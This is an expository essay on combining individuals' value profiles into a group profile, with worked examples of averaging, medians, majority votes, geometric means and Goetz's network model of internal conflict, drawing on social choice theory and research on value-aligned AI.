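# Combining conflicting value profiles: averaging and methods based on latent dimensions

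## What is a value profile, and what does combining several involve?

A value profile is a list of numbers that records how strongly a person or software agent holds each of a set of values, such as security, freedom or tradition. Combining profiles means turning several people's lists into a single list that can represent the group. Much of the mathematics for this comes from social choice theory, the study of how individual opinions become collective decisions, and the surveys used to measure values come from psychology. More recently, computer scientists have taken up the problem because they want software to act on the values of the many people it affects. They usually use the term "value system" for a profile, often together with an account of what each value means.

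*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues) describes a process that starts from what people choose and how they justify it, identifies which values matter in that setting, estimates each person's priorities, and finally combines those priorities in search of a societal consensus. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives a practical reason for wanting such a consensus. Many cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, but few residents take part. Paris drew 137,622 voters in 2023, about 6.5 per cent of its population, and low turnout tends to favour wealthier citizens. A city with a value profile for the whole population could compare it with the votes and correct for differences in who voted.

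### Weights and interpretations

Two people can give security the same importance and still want opposite gun laws, because one thinks gun control makes people safe and the other thinks owning a gun does. A value weight is the importance a person gives to one value relative to the others. An interpretation is the person's judgment of how far each action serves or harms a given value. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that the two people in this example share a weight but differ in interpretation.

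*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) represents each agent with a set of value weights that add up to 1 and a separate table that rates every option under every value. In its example, four friends who care about power, tradition and safety must choose between a private car and car sharing. The first friend rates the private car 7 out of 7 and car sharing 1 out of 7 under all three values. The fourth friend's ratings are the reverse.

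A common way to get from such numbers to a decision is a weighted sum, which Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, adopt because it is simple and easy to interpret:

score of an option = (weight of value 1 × rating under value 1) + (weight of value 2 × rating under value 2) + …

For the first friend, the formula gives the private car 7 and car sharing 1 whatever the weights. Using the fourth friend's weights would not change his result, so the two disagree only in interpretation. The second friend's result does depend on his weights. He rates the private car 6 for power, 3 for tradition and 3 for safety, rates car sharing 2, 5 and 5, and gives the three values weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Car sharing wins by 4.4 to 3.6. If he swapped the weights on safety and power, the private car would win by 4.8 to 3.2.

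Averaging weights therefore cannot settle a dispute about interpretation, and averaging interpretations can also misrepresent people. The mean of the first and fourth friends' ratings is 4 in every cell, which indicates indifference, though neither friend is indifferent. Abia Alonso and colleagues warn that merged judgments of this kind may be ones nobody holds, and they suggest splitting the disputed value in two. With "public security" and "personal security" as separate entries, the gun-law opponents disagree about weights rather than the meaning of a word, and weights can be combined by an ordinary calculation.

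In traffic planning, nearly everyone takes security to mean a low chance of an accident. People disagree more about the meaning of broad values. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe a polluting factory that one person supports because its jobs benefit the community and another opposes for the community's sake. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a society shares one interpretation of each value within a given domain, which they call a grounding, and that only the weights given to the values vary between groups. This makes people's profiles comparable but loses some moral nuance.

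A more basic doubt is whether anyone can write down a person's values as a list. In *Ethics is not geometry*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Phil Goetz (2010) retells a story about a psychology professor who paced as he lectured. His students agreed to look interested whenever he moved to the left of the room and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he gave the whole lecture from the front left corner, and he had not noticed the change. An observer would have recorded a strong preference for that corner, though the professor would not have reported one on a questionnaire. Goetz concludes that a person's values cannot be cleanly separated from their decision-making habits and surroundings. A value profile is therefore a simplification even before it is averaged with others.

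### Rules for combining profiles

An aggregation rule combines all members' profiles into one profile for the group. Three common rules can produce different group profiles from the same members. In the invented example below, Ana, Ben and Cleo each rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they hold three values.

| | Security | Freedom | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 9 | 1 |
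| Cleo | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Median | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Majority above 5? | yes | yes | no |

The mean is the sum of the three numbers divided by three, and is what "averaging" usually refers to. The median is the middle number when the three are sorted. A majority rule needs a yes-or-no question, here whether a person holds the value more strongly than 5, and returns the answer that more than half the members give.

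The mean changes whenever any single number changes. If Cleo's 10 for tradition fell to 5, the mean for tradition would drop from 5 to 3.3, while the median would stay at 4 and the majority would still answer no. One extreme member therefore affects the median less than the mean. The median profile also combines numbers from different members, with Ben's 7 for security, Cleo's 6 for freedom and Ana's 4 for tradition. Other rules choose the profile closest to the members' profiles. *Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support* (Lera Leri, 2024) uses a family of these rules that ranges from maximum utility to maximum fairness.

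The choice of units also affects the result. The table holds strengths, which each person may set as high or low as they like. Strengths become weights when each number is divided by that person's total, which is 14 for Ana and 17 for each of the others. The mean weights are 39.5 per cent for security, 29.4 for freedom and 31.1 for tradition. Freedom and tradition tied in the first calculation, but tradition now leads, even though nobody's opinion has changed. This is because Ana gave four points to tradition and none to freedom, and each of her points counts for more after the conversion because she handed out fewer than the others.

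### Three complaints about a combined profile

The medians of the same weights are 41.2, 35.3 and 28.6 per cent, which add up to about 105, even though Ana, Ben and Cleo each gave weights that add up to exactly 100. This combined profile is inconsistent, meaning that it breaks a constraint that every member's profile obeys.

This kind of inconsistency occurs in ordinary votes. Suppose three residents of a town all accept that spending more on both parks and roads requires a higher tax. The first wants to spend more on both and raise the tax. The second wants to spend more only on parks, and the third only on roads, both without a tax rise. If the town follows the majority on each question separately, it will spend more on both parks and roads without raising the tax, which is unworkable even though each resident's own budget was workable.

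A profile can satisfy every constraint and still contain values that conflict in practice. Suppose one flatmate cares about quiet and early nights, and the other about music and late guests. A household policy that holds all four values at half strength contains no contradiction, but almost any plan for a Friday evening serves two of them and goes against the other two. Goetz measures this as internal conflict, which is how far the values in one profile recommend opposite behaviour, with a lower figure meaning more agreement. The idea that values can conflict is familiar in psychology. Shalom Schwartz, whose list of basic values many researchers use, treats values as a system in which some support and others oppose one another. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of power and achievement, which may clash with benevolence and universalism.

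The last complaint is that a combined profile represents nobody. If half of a family wants a week by the sea and half wants a week in the mountains, a hotel at the midpoint is a coherent choice that no one wanted. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues start from the worry that where people cluster around several different views, a single consensus may fall in the empty space between the clusters.

These faults can occur separately. If a new flatmate likes some quiet and some parties, the half-strength policy now represents somebody, but its internal conflict is as high as before. If the group instead adopts the profile of one member picked at random, that profile cannot be inconsistent, because it obeys all the shared constraints, but it may suit only that member. Fixing one fault may not fix the others, so it makes little sense to ask whether averaging "works" without saying which fault is meant.

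### Values that vary together

All the rules above treat security, freedom and tradition as separate columns. In surveys, the columns are rarely independent, since people who score high on one item tend to score high on certain others. Surface values are values as people state them or as survey items ask for them. In the following invented survey, four people rate two surface values from 1 to 5.

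| | Obeying rules | Keeping customs |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Person 4 | 5 | 4 |

Covariance measures how far two items rise and fall together. To calculate it, we multiply each person's distance from the mean on one item by their distance from the mean on the other, then average the products. Both items here have a mean of 3. Person 1 is 2 below the mean on rules and 1 below on customs, which gives a product of 2. The other three people also have a product of 2, so the covariance is 2. A negative covariance would mean that one item tends to fall as the other rises, and a covariance near zero would mean no steady straight-line relation. An item's variance is its covariance with itself, which is 2.5 for each item here.

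Principal component analysis replaces correlated items with new, uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by how much of the variation each captures. In this survey, the first combination is in effect the sum of the two answers and the second is their difference. The sum captures 90 per cent of the total variation, so an analyst could keep only the sum for each person and lose little information.

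Factor analysis assumes that people differ in something nobody asked about directly, perhaps a general respect for convention, and that this shapes their answers to both questions. Such an unobserved variable, inferred from how surface values vary together across people, is called a latent dimension. If both items depend on it equally, it accounts for 2 of the 2.5 units of variance in each item, and the remaining 0.5 is noise specific to that item. The name "respect for convention" is an interpretation, and the arithmetic does not prove that any such trait exists. Principal component analysis provides even weaker evidence of one, because it returns a first component for any data that vary at all.

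These methods are best known for their use in the study of personality. Goetz describes how psychologists reduced thousands of answers to a few underlying traits, most famously the Big Five. He suggests that the many things people say they care about might likewise reflect a few values that are independent of one another.

### Where the question comes from

The dispute over averaging grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a powerful artificial intelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had become more the people we wish to be. Yudkowsky illustrates the extrapolation with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred's volition is for box B, even though his decision is for box A.

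Billions of extrapolated volitions will not all agree, and "coherent" refers to how the system handles their disagreement. The system acts where many volitions agree strongly and no strong disagreement counters them. Yudkowsky considers the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. He also wants the system to require less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. The method neither averages profiles nor provides a formula, and Yudkowsky calls several of the quantities in it ad hoc and expects better ones to replace them.

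Averaging is an obvious way to fill such a gap, and Goetz reported in 2010 that many people had suggested it. He objected that evolution and reflection have, at least to some degree, fitted a person's values to one another, and that averaging each value separately undoes this fit. He supported the objection with a simple network model in which the averaged profile has more internal conflict than the members' profiles have on average.

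Goetz allowed that his argument would not apply to latent values that are truly independent of one another, if a very thorough factor analysis could identify them. He doubted that principal component analysis alone would be enough, since the first dozen components might mean something while the next thousand merely fitted chance patterns in the data. His exception raises the question of whether sorting values into a few latent dimensions before averaging prevents a group profile that is inconsistent, in conflict with itself or representative of nobody. This question applies well beyond artificial intelligence.

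## When does averaging produce an inconsistent profile?

Averaging is safest when each profile is a utility function, a list of numbers showing how much a person values each possible outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing a holiday. Ana gives the sea 10, the mountains 0 and a city 4, while Ben gives them 0, 10 and 8. The averages are 5, 5 and 6, so the city ranks highest in the averaged profile.

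A utility function also has to cover uncertain options. In expected-utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A coin toss between the sea and the mountains therefore has an expected utility of 5 for both Ana and Ben, and also in the averaged profile. Ana and Ben get the same result whether they calculate expected utilities before or after averaging, because both steps only multiply numbers by fixed amounts and add them. A weighted sum of expected-utility functions is therefore itself an expected-utility function.

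Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, went further and argued that a group's utility must equal a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant. He assumed that the group's preferences among gambles fit expected-utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, which economists call Pareto indifference.

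To see why, we can describe each gamble by the list of expected utilities it gives the members, such as (5, 5) for the coin toss. By Pareto indifference, two gambles with the same list are equally good for the group, so the group's valuation depends only on the list. By expected-utility theory, the value of a mixture of two gambles must be the probability-weighted average of their values, so an even mixture is worth exactly halfway between them. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which gives its own proof and cites several earlier ones.

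The two assumptions don't determine the weights or even their signs. A group that always wanted the opposite of what Ana wants would satisfy both. A stronger condition excludes such groups by requiring the group to prefer a gamble whenever at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. *Measure of Morality* (2025) also considers impartiality, under which exchanging the members' utilities changes nothing, so the weights must be equal.

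Even with equal weights, the result depends on the units of each person's utility function. Doubling every number in Ana's function would not change the preferences it describes, but the averages would become 10 for the sea, 5 for the mountains and 8 for the city, and the sea would win. Both averaged profiles are consistent, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) adds that such numbers may not measure anyone's well-being accurately, so a weighted sum of them is not necessarily a sum of welfare.

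Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, derive weighted averages from a different requirement. They require that if two separate subgroups both prefer one option to another, the combined group must prefer it too. For linear rankings, which order options by a weighted sum of their features, they prove that a rule meets this requirement exactly when it is a weighted average with positive weights. Each member then has the same relative weight in every group. The proof assumes minimal agreement among the members and enough variety in their profiles.

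Value weights produce rankings of this kind when everyone interprets the values the same way. An action's score under the averaged weights then equals the mean of its scores under each member's weights.

### Disagreement about probabilities

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes all members and the group use the same probabilities. But people who disagree about values often disagree about the facts too. Dietrich illustrates the difficulty with two gentlemen who must decide whether to fight a duel. Not fighting is worth 0 to both.

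| | Utility if 1 wins | Utility if 2 wins | Probability that 1 wins | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | +0.85 |
| Averaged utilities and probabilities | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

Both men want the duel because each expects to win it. The averaged profile assigns even chances to an outcome worth 0.5 and an outcome worth −2, so it ranks the duel below not fighting.

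The general problem remains whatever weights are chosen. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) considered groups whose members each have their own probabilities and utilities. He required the group to have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, like any rational individual, and to follow every unanimous preference. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, in a technical sense, the group has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If the group must also side with members who have a preference when the others are indifferent, no group profile can meet these requirements unless, as Mongin later put it, the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

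The gentlemen could average their final expected utilities instead, which gives +0.475 and preserves their agreement. But across all possible bets, no single set of probabilities and single utility function would produce these averages, so the group's ranking would not reflect a coherent set of beliefs and values.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, from whom Dietrich takes the duel example, weaken the unanimity requirement. The group has to follow a unanimous preference only when the consequences depend on events to which the members assign the same probabilities. Under this weaker requirement, the group can average both utilities and probabilities. The gentlemen disagree about who would win, so the group does not have to follow their shared wish to fight.

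### Constraints that averages keep or break

Profiles often have to obey constraints, and averaging preserves some of them. If Ana's value weights add up to 1 and Ben's do too, the averages also add up to 1. This holds for every linear constraint, meaning one that only multiplies quantities by fixed numbers and adds them. Averaging also preserves linear limits, so if no member gives tradition more than twice the weight of security, the average profile does not either.

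Averaging can produce an inconsistent profile when one value must equal the product of others. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) describe three experts who estimate an economy's output per worker, number of workers and gross domestic product (GDP). All three accept that GDP equals output per worker multiplied by the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
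|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Every expert's row is correct, but the average row is not, because 103 × 30 is 3,090. The row of medians is also incorrect, because 106 × 26 is 2,756.

The covariance between the two factors accounts for the gap in the averages:

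mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

Here the expert with the lowest figure for output per worker has the highest figure for workers, and the covariance is about −74. Adding this to 3,090 gives 3,016. If all three experts agreed on either factor, the covariance would be zero and the averages would fit the equation.

Each profile can be treated as a point in space. Points that satisfy a linear equation lie on a line or a plane, and so does the midpoint between any two of them. The points that satisfy the GDP equation form a curved surface, so the midpoint between two of them may not lie on it.

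Averaging preserves some nonlinear constraints. Suppose two positive quantities must have a product of at least 4. The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) both qualify, and so does their average, (2.5, 2.5), with a product of 6.25. If the product had to be at most 4, the same two pairs would still qualify but their average would not. Averaging preserves a constraint when every point on the straight line between any two permitted profiles is also permitted.

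Attitudes to time are an example closer to values. Suppose Ana values a benefit one year away at 0.5 times what it would be worth now, Ben values it at 0.9 times, and both apply the same factor again for each further year. Their two-year factors are then 0.25 and 0.81, the squares of their one-year factors. The average factors are 0.7 for one year and 0.53 for two. Since 0.7 squared is 0.49, the averaged profile doesn't apply the same factor each year, although Ana and Ben both do.

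A group that used these averages would change its plans just because time had passed. Given a choice between 100 euros in one year and 136 euros in two, it would decide to wait for the 136 euros, because 0.53 × 136 is about 72 and 0.7 × 100 is only 70. A year later it would take the 100 euros, because the 136 would then be worth only 95. Ana would choose the 100 euros both times, and Ben the 136. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences* concludes that consistency in such cases requires rewards that depend on the past as well as the present situation.

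### Yes-or-no judgments

Inconsistency also arises when a group turns graded support into definite answers. The town vote on parks, roads and taxes was an example of the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars described in courts with several judges. The paradox can also occur with values. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo agree that their town should adopt a curfew if and only if security is a priority and a curfew would serve it.

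| | Is security a priority? | Would a curfew serve security? | Adopt the curfew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts each of the two grounds for a curfew, but a majority also rejects the curfew. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the averages are 2/3 for each ground and 1/3 for the curfew. These averages are consistent, because when two-thirds of the group accept each ground, the share who accept both can be anything from one-third to two-thirds. The contradiction appears only when the group rounds each average to a yes or a no, which it may have to do because a town must either adopt a curfew or not.

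Dietrich and List prove a theorem that generalizes these examples to every problem they call non-simple. In a non-simple problem, three or more answers can conflict even though dropping any one of them would make the rest compatible. For example, an output per worker of 100,000 euros, a workforce of 30 million and a GDP of 2,000 billion euros cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

For a non-simple problem, no aggregation rule can satisfy all six of the following conditions.

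| Condition | Meaning | Does averaging satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every combination of consistent member profiles. | Yes |
| Collective rationality | The group profile is always consistent. | Not in general |
| Anonymity | It does not matter which member holds which profile. | Yes |
| Pairwise neutrality | If the group splits into two camps, each united behind one profile, and one camp wins, that camp would also win if the two exchanged profiles. | Yes |
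| Issuewise independence | The group's answer on each issue depends only on the members' answers on that issue. | Yes |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If one member switches to the group's profile, the group's profile stays the same. | No |

Averaging fails the last condition even with a single value. If four people give a value 10, 10, 20 and 20, the average is 15. If someone who said 10 switches to the group's average of 15, the average rises to 16.25.

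Under the theorem, averaging can still produce consistent profiles in some non-simple problems. For example, choosing weights for three values that must add up to 1 is a non-simple problem, because 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 conflict together but any two of them are compatible. The constraint is linear, so the averaged weights also add up to 1. Averaging therefore satisfies collective rationality and violates only reinforcement monotonicity. The median satisfies reinforcement monotonicity but can produce weights that do not add up to 1, as in the earlier example where the medians added up to 105 per cent.

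Dietrich and List show that any rule that works for all consistent profiles but breaks reinforcement monotonicity lets some members gain by misreporting. Under averaging, someone who thinks the group gives security too little weight can raise the average by overstating how much weight they give it themselves.

They consider the first four conditions in the table hard to give up and the last two more open to challenge. There is no obvious reason why a group's estimate of GDP should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment. A group gives up issuewise independence if it votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion, or if it chooses the consistent profile closest to its members' profiles.

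### Ratio judgments

Averaging can produce an inconsistent profile when people express their values as ratios. In Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method, people compare items two at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose Ana considers freedom four times as important as security, and Ben considers it a quarter as important. The arithmetic mean of 4 and 1/4 is 2.125. The ratios of security to freedom are 1/4 and 4, which also average 2.125. In the averaged profile, each value is therefore more than twice as important as the other.

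Each person's two ratios multiply to 1, but their arithmetic averages break this constraint. The geometric mean keeps it because, for two numbers, it is the square root of their product, which here is 1 in both directions. János Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that no other rule meets a set of natural conditions. Reversing a comparison must invert the group's ratio, a ratio that everyone states must become the group's ratio, and multiplying everyone's ratio by the same number must multiply the group's ratio by that number. The proof also assumes that the group's ratio combines a separate contribution from each member. Without this assumption, the median of an odd number of ratios would also meet the conditions. *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) uses Aczél and Saaty's result to defend the geometric mean.

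The geometric mean works because it amounts to averaging logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. It would also work for the economists' table, where the geometric means are about 102.3 thousand euros per worker, 29.4 million workers and 3,004 billion euros of GDP. Before rounding, these satisfy the equation exactly.

However, changing the scale can break other constraints. Suppose Ana gives security, freedom and tradition weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Ben gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.9. Rescaling them to add up to 1 raises security to about 0.56, although both Ana and Ben gave it 0.5. Ordinary averaging would keep it at 0.5. Dietrich and List warn that if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary, an average has no meaning independent of the scale.

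Probabilities have a similar structure. When people learn that one possibility is false, they should remove it and keep the ratios between the others, according to Bayes' rule. In Dietrich's duel, gentleman 1 assigns a probability of 0.85 to gentleman 1 being stronger, 0.05 to gentleman 2 being stronger, and 0.10 to gentleman 2 having a superior weapon. Gentleman 2 assigns these possibilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The averages are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the group considers gentleman 1 five times as likely as gentleman 2 to be stronger.

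Now both men learn that there is no superior weapon. If the group updates its averaged probabilities, the ratio stays at 5 to 1 and the duel is worth about +0.08. If the men update first and then average, the ratio falls to 2.6 to 1 and the duel is worth −0.19. Whether the group accepts the duel therefore depends on whether it averages before or after updating. The geometric mean gives a ratio of about 4.1 to 1 in either order. Dietrich proves, under mild further conditions, that a group that updates rationally must combine its members' probabilities geometrically and their utilities by a weighted sum.

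Even geometric means can override a unanimous preference if a group takes them too early. Forman and Peniwati give an example with three equally important criteria and two options, here called plan A and plan B. On the first criterion, two people prefer plan B by 2 to 1, and the third prefers plan A by 99 to 1. The second criterion has the same split, except that a different person prefers plan A by 99 to 1. On the third, everyone prefers plan B by 9 to 1.

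Each person scores the plans by dividing one point between them on each criterion, in proportion to the ratio, and then averaging over the criteria. If the extreme ratios are the same on both criteria, plan A gets 0.26 from one person and 0.47 from each of the other two, so all three prefer plan B. If the group first takes the geometric mean of the ratios on each criterion, the extreme opinions dominate the first two criteria and plan A wins with 0.53.

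Forman and Peniwati argue that this reversal matters only in some groups. They say that members who set aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation can merge their judgments at the start, while people who act for themselves and have different value systems should combine their final scores, which always respects a unanimous preference. *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) reports similar advice, to merge judgments when experts have already agreed on a common assessment framework.

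Van Den Honert and Lootsma, in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, attribute the reversal to the way the model represents the group's decision and propose a geometric procedure that avoids it. If people multiply the ratios across criteria instead of adding up points, the result is the same whether the group merges their judgments before or after scoring. But this also changes what the members prefer. In Forman and Peniwati's example, the two people with an extreme opinion would now favour plan A, so there would be no unanimous preference to preserve.

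### Averaging weights and interpretations separately

A similar reversal can occur with ordinary averages when people differ in both their value weights and their interpretations. Suppose a town proposes a festival. Ana cares only about tradition and thinks the festival would revive old customs but keep outsiders away. Ben cares only about openness and thinks it would attract outsiders but dilute the customs. Each of them rates the festival from −1 to 1 under each value.

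| | Weight of tradition | Weight of openness | Rating for tradition | Rating for openness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Averaged profile | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Ana and Ben both support the festival, but the averaged profile opposes it. The averaged weights add up to 1 and the averaged ratings stay within their limits, so checking the weights or ratings alone would not reveal a problem.

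The cause is again that the averaged profile multiplies average weights by average ratings. The mean of the members' scores equals the averaged profile's score plus the covariance between weight and rating for each value. In this example, the averaged profile scores −0.25 and each of the two covariances is 0.375, which gives the +0.5 on which Ana and Ben agree. The covariances are positive because each person gives more weight to the value that they think the festival serves. If people shared either their weights or their ratings, the covariances would be zero and the reversal could not happen. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore rule it out when they assume that a society shares one interpretation of each value.

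Another remedy is to weight each person's rating under a value by how much they care about that value. Only Ana's rating would then count under tradition, and only Ben's under openness. The group would rate the festival 0.5 under both values, and its score would be +0.5. With ratings weighted this way, the group's score always equals the mean of the members' scores. But people who care little about security would have little influence on what counts as making the town safe, even if they know more about crime than those who care most.

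The group may have no reason to preserve Ana and Ben's agreement. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike their old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change almost nothing else. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge. The two groups' reasons conflict, and at least one group is wrong about what the bridge will do.

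Mongin's argument is strongest when interpretations are predictions. Ana and Ben cannot both be right about whether the festival will attract outsiders, and the town could look at what happened in similar places before it decides. The argument is weaker when they disagree about what a value means, because there may be no fact that would show either of them is wrong. Mongin also denies that spurious unanimity supports the opposite choice, so his argument does not justify the averaged profile's score of −0.25 either.

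## Why might an averaged profile conflict with itself more than its sources do?

Goetz's claim that averaging undoes the fit between a person's values rests on a small model of how values support or oppose each other.

### Values as a network

Goetz treats a profile as a network in which each value is a node. Each node has a strength from 0 to 1, which measures how strongly the person holds that value. Each pair of values has a link from −1 to 1, which measures the correlation between the behaviour the two values favour. The link is 1 if they always favour the same actions and −1 if they always favour opposite ones. Strengths differ from person to person, but the links are the same for everyone because the environment fixes them.

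Internal conflict is then a single number:

internal conflict = −(sum over all pairs of values of link × strength × strength)

Two fully held values contribute −1 if they always agree and +1 if they always disagree. A value held at 0 contributes nothing. When a reader asked how a value can recommend behaviour, Goetz replied that he was not describing how minds work. He suggested estimating the links by listing the outcomes each value favours, watching what a person does to get a realistic range of situations, and counting how often two values favour opposite outcomes.

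The flatmates who disagreed about quiet and parties fit this model. Suppose Ana cares about quiet and early nights, and Ben cares about music and late guests. Quiet and early nights have a link of 1, as do music and late guests. Every other pair has a link of −1.

| | Quiet | Early nights | Music | Late guests | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
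| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The averaged profile has more internal conflict than either flatmate's own. In the proof, Goetz explains why by comparing it with a profile assembled at random. For each value separately, we pick a member at random and copy the strength of that member's value. With Ana and Ben this takes four coin tosses, and the result might be Ana's own profile or combine her love of quiet with Ben's love of late guests.

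Because the draws are independent, the expected product of two strengths in the assembled profile equals the product of their means, which is also the product of the two strengths in the averaged profile. The averaged profile therefore has exactly as much internal conflict as a randomly assembled profile has on average, for any set of links and any group size.

To show that averaging makes anything worse, Goetz needs more than the proof. He also asks readers to accept the empirical assumption that real people's values fit together better than values drawn at random from different people. He points out that there are few countries where conservatives favour peace and liberals favour war. But he admits that party competition, or the statistical methods that look for a main political dimension, might produce such patterns without anyone trying to be consistent.

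### When averaging adds conflict

A little more algebra shows what the answer depends on. For each pair of values, the members' mean internal conflict contains the mean of the products of their strengths, while the averaged profile's conflict contains the product of the means. The difference between these is the covariance, as it was in the economists' GDP table. Subtracting the members' mean conflict from the conflict of the averaged profile therefore leaves:

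added conflict = sum over all pairs of values of link × covariance across members

For Ana and Ben, the two supporting pairs each have a covariance of 0.25, and the four opposed pairs each have −0.25. Multiplying each covariance by the pair's link gives +0.25 for every pair. The six pairs add up to 1.5, which is the difference between +0.5 and −1 in the table.

Averaging can also reduce conflict. Suppose one flatmate holds quiet and music at full strength and nothing else, while the other holds early nights and late guests. Each has an internal conflict of +1. Averaging again gives 0.5 for every value, but the conflict is now +0.5, so the added conflict is −0.5. Added conflict is positive only if, on balance, people tend to hold mutually supporting values together and opposed values separately. It is zero if the strengths of different values vary independently across people.

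The links and covariances in the formula should come from different sources, because the links concern what the values recommend and the covariances concern who holds them. A researcher who used the correlations between people's survey answers as the links would find, by construction, that averaging never reduces conflict, because a correlation always has the same sign as the covariance it comes from. People may also hold two values together for reasons unrelated to behaviour, for example because one political party happened to adopt both. Such a pair has a covariance but a link near zero, so averaging it adds almost no conflict.

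Fixed links are a strong assumption too. The two people who disagreed about gun laws would need different links between security and the freedom to own a gun, negative for one and positive for the other. Links can also change while everyone's values stay the same. If Ana and Ben soundproof a room, the link between quiet and music moves towards zero, and much of the conflict in the averaged profile disappears.

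The result also depends on how finely the list divides values. Suppose quiet is the only value on the list, and Ana holds it at 1 and Ben at 0. Neither their profiles nor the average can have internal conflict, because there are no pairs of values. If the list has separate entries for "quiet" and "peace", with a link of 1, Ana's conflict is −1, Ben's is 0 and the averaged profile's is −0.25. The added conflict is 0.25, although Ana and Ben disagree no more than before.

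One reader argued that two highly correlated values are redundant, so evolution might as well delete one. He expected natural profiles to have internal conflict near zero. Goetz answered that this might hold for deep values, the ones that remain after factor analysis, but that he was modelling surface values.

Another way to deal with overlap is to change how a profile produces decisions. *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024) proposes a decision model for software agents that includes interactions between the values in Schwartz's list. The model scores actions with a Choquet integral, a formula in which the combined importance of several values need not equal the sum of their separate importances. For example, quiet and peace together could count for little more than either does alone.

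### Is an averaged profile unstable?

Goetz also claims that an averaged profile would not last. He reasons that if changing one or two strengths would reduce a person's internal conflict, evolution or the person would probably have made the change already. Existing profiles should therefore be local minima, meaning that no small change lowers their conflict, but an average of local minima need not be a local minimum itself.

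His example has three values, A, B and C. The links between A and B and between B and C are both 1, and the link between A and C is −1.

| | A | B | C | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Another person | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Average with A raised to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The added conflict of 0.25 comes entirely from the pair A and C, whose covariance is −0.25 and whose link is −1. Raising A in the averaged profile brings the conflict back down to −1, so the average is not a local minimum.

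These links cannot be correlations, because if A always agrees with B, and B always agrees with C, then A must always agree with C. But correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 are possible, and they halve every conflict figure in the table. The average still has more conflict than the two people, so Goetz's point holds.

Network researchers call three items with this pattern of links an unbalanced triad. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of networks with positive and negative links, treats unbalanced triads among a person's beliefs as a sign of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Anyone who holds all three of Goetz's values at full strength will face some conflict among them.

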